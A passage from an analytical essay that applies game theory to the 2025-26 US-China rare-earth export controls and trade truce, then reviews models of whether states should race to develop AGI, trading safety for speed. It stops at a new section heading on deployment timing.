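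The discount factor also covers the chance that the game will end. A leader who values next year at 0.95 of this year, but has an 80% chance of being in office then, acts as if the factor were 0.76. Punishment that takes two years would still deter this leader, because 0.76² is 0.58, but a three-year delay would be too long, because 0.76³ is 0.44.

A heavier penalty can make up for a delay. If the punishment reduced the cheating state's payoff to −3 instead of 1, cooperation would require a discount factor of only 0.71 even with a four-period delay. But heavy penalties usually also hurt the state that imposes them, which makes them less credible.

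### When a state should wait

Some delays are unavoidable. A government first has to find out that the other side has broken an agreement. Monthly rare-earth shipments vary so much that a drop in one month is weak evidence of a violation, and a secret advance in AI would be even harder to detect. Officials then have to draft rules. A government may also lack the means to retaliate. Japan has faced Chinese export restrictions since 2010 and put $250 million into the Australian miner Lynas to develop another source of rare earths. Lynas did not produce commercial quantities of dysprosium, a metal used in high-performance magnets, until May 2025, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

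A state that could retaliate today may also choose to wait so that it can still use the threat in later negotiations. But the threat weakens as the target builds stockpiles and finds other suppliers. In a year-long cut-off, for example, a buyer that loses 5 units for each month without supplies would lose about 59 if it had one week's stock and 30 if it had six months' stock.

Whether to wait depends on both sides' vulnerability. Suppose a rare-earth cut-off would cost the United States 50, so Beijing could use it to win concessions worth up to 50. American retaliation would cost China 40. A confrontation now is therefore worth 10 to Beijing. Let A be the American loss and C the Chinese loss. Waiting from year 0 to year 1 raises the value of a confrontation if A₁ − C₁ is larger than A₀ − C₀, which is the same as

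C₀ − C₁ > A₀ − A₁

China does better by waiting if its vulnerability is falling faster than America's. With discounting, China's vulnerability has to fall faster by some margin, because δ(A₁ − C₁) must exceed A₀ − C₀. The table uses invented figures and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Year | American loss | Chinese loss | Value to Beijing that year | Value seen from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
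| 1 | 45 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 38 | 13 | 25 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 8 | 17 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 |

If Beijing retaliates at all, it does best to wait two years. Waiting a third year would reduce the American loss by 13 points and the Chinese loss by only 5. The Chinese loss would fall by a larger percentage (38%, against 34% for the American loss), but the best timing depends on the reductions in points.

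Peace itself also has value. If the truce were worth even 3 a year to China and could last indefinitely, its total value would be 30, more than a confrontation would be worth in any year. Beijing would then never carry out its threat, and would keep it only to deter Washington from breaking the truce. Washington also has a reason to prolong the truce, since its own loss shrinks every year.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

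China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, imposed in December 2024, affected little trade. The 2025 controls did far more damage. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages. Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule?*, a briefing for Global Trade Alert, reports that some manufacturers had only about a week's supply of magnets, that Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan and that Indian carmakers cut output.

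The two governments agreed a 90-day truce, later extended. Analysts told NDTV that the shortages helped get Trump to negotiate. If so, the controls worked as a threat, because the United States gave something up to get the goods back.

On 9 October 2025, three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, Beijing added five more rare earths to the list and announced that foreign companies would need its approval to export magnets in which Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The rule resembled the American one that covers foreign goods made with American technology. Beijing also restricted exports of the know-how for refining rare earths and making magnets, which would have made it harder for other countries to build their own industries. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff.

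The two leaders met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year and to issue general licences for rare-earth metals and magnets. The United States agreed to delay for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, adding thousands of Chinese firms. Washington also cut its tariffs, and Beijing promised to buy soybeans and act against the fentanyl trade.

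But the truce left the April licensing system in place, although Trump said the rare-earth question was settled and the White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its controls. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) points out that the American summary of the leaders' next summit, in Beijing in May 2026, mentioned only Chinese promises to address shortages.

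### What China shipped during the truce

Evenett compared Chinese customs data for the six months after the Busan meeting with the same months in the four previous years. China exported 33.2 million kilograms of magnets, about a quarter more than the average. The European Union received more than in any of those years, and shipments to Japan were 50% above average. Shipments to the United States were 9% below average, and those of mixed and alloyed rare-earth metals were 60% below.

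Later figures show a larger shortfall. China's magnet exports to the United States averaged 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 586 in 2022 to 2024, according to The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) reports that CSIS researchers found American rare-earth imports still nearly 75% below their earlier level a year after the truce. The estimates probably differ because magnet shipments have recovered more than shipments of the scarcer metals.

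Yttrium, used in coatings that protect jet engines from heat, is the worst case. CSIS reports that China sent the United States 17 tons between April and December 2025, down from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. By May 2026 the price had risen 15-fold, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *China’s rare earth grip persists despite Trump-Xi summit, BMI says*. Evenett found that the United States received no yttrium metal in the six months after the Busan meeting, but his data leave out oxides and compounds.

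Evenett suggests the American shortfall may be "delayed punishment" for starting the 2025 trade war. He also warns that low shipments can reflect weak demand or unused licences. Four of the five metals the United States did not receive after Busan had also failed to arrive in at least one earlier six-month period. Still, weak demand is hard to reconcile with shortages of yttrium, and slow licensing alone would not explain why Europe and Japan did so much better.

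China's licences specify a quantity for each customer and favour established buyers. These terms make it harder to build up stocks, whether or not Beijing intended that, so the threat of a cut-off remains. American officials have complained, but Trump and other senior figures were reluctant to press the matter, according to The Business Times' sources. This resembles the lopsided bargain in the folk theorem example, in which a patient state tolerates some cheating to avoid a complete breakdown.

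### How China retaliated in 2026

During the truce, Beijing also gave itself more ways to retaliate. Regulations of 7 April 2026 let officials investigate and act against foreign companies and governments that discriminate against Chinese supply chains, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Six days later, another set authorised countermeasures against foreign laws that extend to China, such as those imposing sanctions on third parties. Officials can deny people entry, expel them and seize their assets.

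A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that earlier countermeasures were mostly about trade and no longer sufficient. Some of China's earlier restraint may therefore have been forced. The supply-chain rules also make it riskier for foreign companies to diversify. Michael Hart, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, complained that a company that reduces its dependence on China now risks an investigation, while China can cut its purchases from foreign firms with little consequence.

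Beijing attacked diversification more directly on 22 June. The Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and dozens of other Chinese entities to its list of companies that it says support China's military. Beijing responded by barring exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are central to American efforts to replace Chinese supplies. It also banned government purchases from 46 American firms, some of which could not legally sell weapons to China anyway, according to The Straits Times' *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*.

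In the waiting model, slowing American diversification keeps the American loss high for longer and gives Beijing more time. The practical effect is probably small. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore said the listed companies relied little on China, and by CSIS's count Washington has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth supply. Still, the listings showed that Beijing knew which companies mattered.

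China retaliated again on 5 August. Washington had just banned imports from 43 more Chinese companies over forced labour, and the American telecoms regulator had restricted Chinese drones, routers and robots over the previous months. Beijing tightened reviews of drone-part exports to the United States, blacklisted seven American organisations, suspended factory inspections by American certifiers and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. China's commerce ministry called these measures restrained overall and said it would go further if Washington added restrictions, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security.

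None of these responses ended a pause that China had agreed in Busan.

### The chip rule and the extended truce

The Busan pauses were due to run out in November 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the October controls until 10 November, and its *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended the gallium ban until 27 November. The White House's *Executive Order No. 14358* suspended higher American tariffs until 10 November.

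In September the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months. Washington had considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*. China published its main extensions on 9 November, as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported.

A week later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad. On 17 November the Chinese commerce ministry said that the rule ran counter to the two leaders' understandings and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could have retaliated without a new rule by letting the gallium pause expire on 27 November, but on 24 November it announced that the pause would continue for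 two months. The expiry dates and the controls still in force are as follows, according to AsiaOne, VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and related technology | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
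| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| China's additional 24% tariff on American goods | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| China's special port fees on American ships | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| American port fees on Chinese ships | Paused until 9 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths and magnets | In force |
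| China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force |

The gallium pause still ends 17 days after the main truce, so Beijing will be able to see what happens to the truce before it decides on gallium.

On 25 November, Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods that would take effect early in 2027 and could double to 40% if China does not engage adequately (ETV Bharat, 2026, *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back*). Beijing had said in July that the United States had promised to cap its replacement tariffs at 20% (Avcioglu, 2026, *China says US pledged to cap tariffs on Chinese goods at 20%*). China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond but announced no countermeasure.

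### Why Beijing held back

Beijing has often retaliated quickly, so it probably did not need more time to prepare a response to the chip rule.

| American action | Chinese response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Global tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| Ban on approving new foreign drones, December 2025 | Tighter reviews of drone-part exports | More than 7 months |
| Pentagon list, June 2026 | Export ban on ten American companies | Under 3 weeks |
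| Import ban on 43 Chinese companies, 31 July 2026 | Sanctions on six American organisations | 5 days |
| Chip rule, 16 November 2026 | A warning, but no countermeasure by late November | |

One explanation is that China is waiting to see what Washington decides. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said this and added that China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. That harm is still unknown, because existing data centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Trump's role in Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia also gave Beijing some reason to expect weak enforcement.

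Patience also makes sense for China in the waiting model, at least for now. Domestic production met only a third of US rare-earth consumption in 2025, and MP Materials' new magnet factory is not due to open until 2028. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said that Beijing could accept a two-month extension because the United States could not end its dependence in that time. But China's dependence on foreign chips and memory may not fall quickly either. If the American projects succeed, China's case for waiting will probably weaken after about 2028.

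A different explanation is that the truce works like an exchange of hostages. Rulers once guaranteed treaties by handing over relatives, whom the other side could harm if the rulers broke their word. If either side breaks the truce, Washington risks losing Chinese mineral exports, and Beijing risks losing tariff relief and the delay of the blacklist rule. Goods outside the formal truce play a similar role, since China wants Boeing aircraft and spare parts, and the United States says it needs Chinese yttrium to make jet engines.

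On this account, Beijing can answer hostile measures outside the truce with its own measures outside it, as it did in June and August. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining the option to escalate. But the commerce ministry said the chip rule violated the leaders' understandings. If new technology restrictions had been part of the exchange, Beijing would presumably have let the minerals ban return. The tacit bargain may have been looser, or Beijing may have cared more about the tariffs.

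Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis. He is purging senior officials, and observers expect him to win a fourth term at the Communist Party's leadership congress in October 2027. The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026) reports that Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told AFP that Xi has a strong incentive to keep relations stable until then. But the congress was also approaching when Beijing retaliated in June and August. Domestic politics may explain why those responses were mild, but not why Beijing didn't respond to the chip rule.

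Beijing may have lacked a good option. CSIS argues that China's rare-earth controls backfired by pushing other countries to build supply chains that bypass China, and another cut-off would speed this up. This drawback doesn't make the threat weak, since the 2025 controls disrupted factories within weeks and yttrium is still scarce. Beijing also could have used the gallium ban, a smaller measure, but chose not to.

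Future events could help to separate these explanations:

- **A 40% American tariff.** This would break the limit that Beijing says Washington accepted. If the truce rests on an exchange of hostages, China should end some of its pauses soon afterwards. A mild response would point to domestic politics or weak options.
- **Strict enforcement of the chip rule, with tariffs at 20% or below.** A patient government would retaliate once it could measure the damage. A government protecting an exchange of hostages would respond only with measures outside the truce.
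- **The end of the party congress.** If Beijing became much more aggressive after October 2027 without a new American provocation, domestic politics would look more important than it does now.
- **More American stocks and suppliers.** If Beijing let its leverage shrink for years without using it or trading it for concessions, patience would become a poor explanation. Either the truce would be worth more to China than the threat, or Beijing would have judged the threat too damaging to use.

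The hostage-exchange explanation fits the record best so far, because Beijing has retaliated repeatedly since Busan without ending any of the pauses it agreed to there. But those pauses have lasted only about a year, and Washington has not yet openly broken the tariff terms. There is even less evidence of whether Beijing will stay patient over the chip rule, which took effect only on 19 November.

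## Whether to race: prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

The prospect of retaliation helps sustain the trade truce, but it may do little to restrain a government that expects to pull far ahead in AI. Whether such a government holds back depends mostly on what a lead is worth, how dangerous haste is, and how likely the rival is to race. Several models derive the payoffs from assumptions about the technology, and they differ on whether racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does.

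### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most of this work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

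A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds d to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

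s × e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e × n)

With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then keep its safety at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives the second team 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut its safety. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2.

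The table shows the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes have enough compute to compete with the leaders, so the race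 has far fewer than 72 teams.

In the table, knowledge can also make the race more dangerous, depending on the numbers. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, however, the risk is lower when everyone knows all the capabilities (42%) than when each team knows only its own (56%).

### What rivals know about each other

In that model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

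Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is high, because cutting corners then gives a larger advantage. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. Two countries that learn they are close both cut safety sharply, while a country that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks. In one set of simulations, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, open information was safer when m was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that.

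Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving his claims, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and knew that the Soviet Union had only 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and the United States prioritized speed.

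The missile example fits the model only up to 1961. In the model, a country that discovers a large lead should relax, but the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

Decisiveness can also rise during a race as scientists learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944.

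Later research complicates the case for secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and never race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy may therefore ease competition between two rivals who have no agreement, but make an agreement harder to keep.

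In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is only weak evidence about states, because the participants risked far less than governments do.

### The price of compute

Governments can also change the race by making compute cheaper or more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The result depends on three numbers:

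- α is how fast safety improves with the compute spent on it.
- β is how fast performance improves with the compute spent on it.
- θ is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1. Doubling both lowers the odds to about 7.6 to 1 if θ is 1.5, but raises them to about 10.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes a race between equal developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

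Subsidising one developer can lower or raise safety, depending on the amount. A small subsidy may lower safety because it intensifies the competition. A very large one makes the rival unable to compete, so the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This second result assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that earned more from a better system would have a reason to keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

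American export controls have the opposite effect of a subsidy, since they make compute more expensive for China. If the same logic applies, moderate controls could make the race more dangerous, while overwhelming ones could make it safer. The American lead is much larger in compute than in models, so it is hard to tell which case applies. Jensen and colleagues also had to test their claims on a limited set of simulations instead of proving them.

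### RAND's condition for a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, ask whether a country should race at all. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain their AI development or speed it up. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. The model uses four quantities:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
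- B is the payoff to the other country, which can adopt AGI later. The first-mover advantage is A − B.
- x is the chance that a country that restrains itself still comes first when its rival speeds up. It is below 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost to each country if either one speeds up. It covers accidents, misuse, loss of control and war.

Suppose the rival restrains itself. A country that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B, and a country that speeds up expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that speeding up is better when

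(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival speeds up, both countries incur c whatever the first one does, so c doesn't affect the first country's choice. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by speeding up too, which is always positive. A country in this model should therefore race whenever its rival does.

With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The first table uses a cost of 8 and lists the American payoff first.

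| Cost of 8 | China restrains | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 70, 70 | 50, 74 |
| US speeds up | 74, 50 | 62, 62 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States does better by speeding up whatever China does. It gains 4 if China restrains itself and 12 if China speeds up. With a cost of 20, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching the other's choice.

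| Cost of 20 | China restrains | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 70, 70 | 38, 62 |
| US speeds up | 62, 38 | 50, 50 |

If Washington thinks Beijing will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is Washington's better choice only when p is above 12/c. With a cost c of 20, Washington has to be more than 60% confident that Beijing will hold back. With a cost of 13 it has to be more than 92% confident, so a danger only just above the threshold of 12 would do little to stop a race between countries that distrust each other.

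Governments can lower the threshold by reducing the first-mover advantage. If the leader shared enough of the benefits to raise B from 40 to 80, the threshold would fall from 12 to 4, and a cost of 8 would be enough to make the race a coordination game. But the leader's promise to share would have to be credible.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same danger. If Washington puts the harm at 20 and Beijing puts it at 8, Beijing will speed up whatever Washington does. Washington should then speed up too, so convincing only one government of the danger is not enough to prevent a race.

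The assumption that a second racer adds no danger matters even more. Suppose the danger from one country racing lowers both countries' payoffs by 8, and the danger from the other racing too lowers them by another 15. If both race, each gets 70 − 23 = 47, which is less than the 50 it would get by letting the other race alone. The game becomes chicken, which the RAND study describes as unrealistic for AGI. If the reductions are 20 and 15 instead, restraint is best whatever the rival does. The case for always matching a racing rival therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds, which nobody has measured.

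### Repeated choices and interim returns

The RAND study also considers a version in which countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. Each round has a chance q of passing without AGI. If q is 0.9, an average of nine rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives. In each of those nine, the countries earn interim returns, such as income from AI products that fall short of AGI.

These returns can remove a prisoner's dilemma or create one. Suppose each country picks one strategy for the whole race. With a cost of 8, speeding up alone gains a country 4 when AGI arrives. But if rushed products lose it 0.5 a round through accidents and unhappy customers, it loses 4.5 over nine rounds, so it restrains itself. With a cost of 20, speeding up alone loses a country 8 when AGI arrives. But if better products earn it an extra 1 a round, it gains 9 over the nine rounds, so it speeds up. The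 second case looks closer to today's AI industry, where companies compete to release the best model.

Countries can also punish each other. Suppose both use the grim trigger and never forgive a breach. With equal interim returns, restraint lasts if

c > (1 − q)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that cheats gains only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but it expects to bear the cost c either way. With c = 8, the countries can sustain restraint as long as the chance of AGI in any round is below two thirds, although the same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma when they chose only once. Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round (q = 0.9), the countries could sustain restraint if detection took ten rounds, but not if it took eleven.

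This optimistic result assumes that a country that cheats loses its lead as soon as the other responds. If it kept its lead until AGI arrived, it would gain the full 12, and a loss of 8 would no longer deter it. The result also depends on verification, because each government must be able to see what the other is doing.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The paper's model allows for a disaster much worse than losing the race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster causes a loss of K, which can be larger than 1. Pausing is completely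 safe, but if a racing state wins, there is a risk r of disaster, which the paper sets at 15%.

One state may be ahead of the other, and the state with more capability is more likely to win. The number σ measures how much luck affects the result. It is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so σ = 0.1 means m = 10. Let w be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

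r(1 + K) ≥ W(1 − w)(1 − exp(−r/σ))

If its rival races, it should still pause when

r(1 + K) ≥ (1 − r)W(1 − w)(exp(r/σ) − 1)

For two equal states with W = 1, r = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, the first condition holds when K is at least about 1.6 and the second when K is at least about 8.9. The next table applies the same formulas to equal states and to states with a capability gap of 0.2, where the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

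| Cost of disaster (K) | Equal states | Capability gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The table lists the four outcomes that Roussel and colleagues identify. In Preemption, racing is the only equilibrium. Trust is a coordination game. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard has less reason to be careful because its haste causes a disaster only if it wins, which is unlikely. In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

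States that are nearly equal have more reason to race because a small gain in speed can change who wins. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium between equal states until K reaches about 8.9, compared with about 1.4 when the gap is 0.2. But a mutual pause becomes possible at a lower K between equals, 1.6 compared with 3.6, because neither is a laggard with little to lose. Equal states therefore have more to gain from an agreement, while a large gap reduces the need for trust once the laggard fears disaster enough.

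Confidence also encourages racing. If σ doubles to 0.2, equal states can sustain a pause once K reaches about 0.8, and mutual racing stops being an equilibrium at about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one state always wins, and σ affects only how reliably the more capable state wins. Superintelligence is eventually built even if both states pause, so a pause in the formulas is closer to slower and safer development than to a permanent ban.

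Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on the perceived harm of a disaster, and that this perceived harm is rising. They point to polls of Americans and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. The evidence about governments is mixed, since the Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

### The assumed 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5%.

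None of these surveys measured the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which is the input to the model. Respondents estimated the danger of advanced AI in general, and some of that danger would remain after a pause. The share of researchers with estimates above 10% also isn't enough to calculate the average estimate.

In the formulas, the 15% is both the risk a racing state takes and its gain in speed, so changing the risk also changes the speed gain. The next table separates the two effects for equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

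| Risk from racing | Pause possible above K = | Racing ends above K = | Pause possible, speed gain fixed | Racing ends, speed gain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

When the speed gain rises with the risk, doubling the risk to 30% makes a pause possible even if a disaster would be less severe, but it also makes mutual racing much harder to escape. When the speed gain stays fixed, a higher risk makes it easier both to pause and to stop racing. If the true risk is 5% and the speed gain is unchanged, a pause can last only if a disaster is almost seven times as bad as a safe win is good.

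Even with these changes, there is always some cost high enough that a pause serves a state's own interest. But the model doesn't give a reliable figure for that cost, and it can't show how close today's governments are to it.

### Would winning be decisive?

The case for racing is strongest if the winner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it would. They argue that an advantage may depend on the size of the lead rather than on being first to reach a particular level of AI capability. A state with very advanced AI might dominate a rival with only today's systems, but not one a few months behind.

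Large leads may also be hard to keep. A follower can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Military strength depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country can make, and better software may not increase that number quickly.

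The main counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead grows into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it harder for the leader to control its own systems. China's best models have so far been only months behind despite its shortage of compute, which supports their view that followers can keep up. But if progress became much faster, a six-month lag would mean a larger gap in capability.

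Three payoff tables set out the argument. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The second lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because a race would be so dangerous. The third also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not be decisive.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant. A state that is certain its rival will restrain itself gets 3 whether it races or not. If it has any doubt, it does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Restraint is the better choice only if racing alone gives less than 3. Their own argument would justify a lower payoff, since a state that races alone also raises the risk of a disaster that would harm it. A payoff of 2 would make this the coordination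 game.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would be militarily decisive but oppose a race to build it. They argue that its decisive power makes a race more dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game.

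In the RAND model, the conclusion depends on how fast the danger grows with the prize. With x = 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the cost is less than a fifth of the first-mover advantage. If A rose to 1,000 and B fell to 0, the cost would have to exceed 200 for the game to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. War might become likely enough to raise the cost that high, since a rival facing permanent defeat has more reason to attack. But Beijing would presumably not count damage to liberal democracy as a cost. A government that thought defeat was as bad as a disaster would also have little reason to hold back, like the teams with an enmity of 1.

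### Why a belief can be enough

Even if winning would not be decisive, governments may race because they think it would be, or because they think their rivals think so. Suppose Washington expects AGI to spread quickly and puts B at 80. With A = 100, x = 0.3 and a cost of 8, its threshold is 4, so it would hold back if it were more than 50% confident that Beijing would too. If Beijing puts B at 40, its threshold is 12 and it will race whatever Washington does. Washington should then race if it thinks it more likely than not that Beijing holds this view.

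Even if Beijing and Washington both believed that B is 80, they would still race if each suspected the other of believing in a decisive advantage. Convincing one government's officials that the prize is smaller than they think would not help unless the other government knew they had changed their minds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing itself spreads the belief that losing would be terrible, because a state that speeds up gives its rival a reason to think so. In 2025 they doubted that a race had begun, and warned that American efforts to win one could start it. In 2024, a commission advising Congress had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Statements like this are easy to make, but a rival may still take them seriously because ignoring them would be dangerous if they were true.

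The original Manhattan Project also began with a mistaken belief about a rival. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

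## When to deploy: moving first under a shared risk of catastrophe

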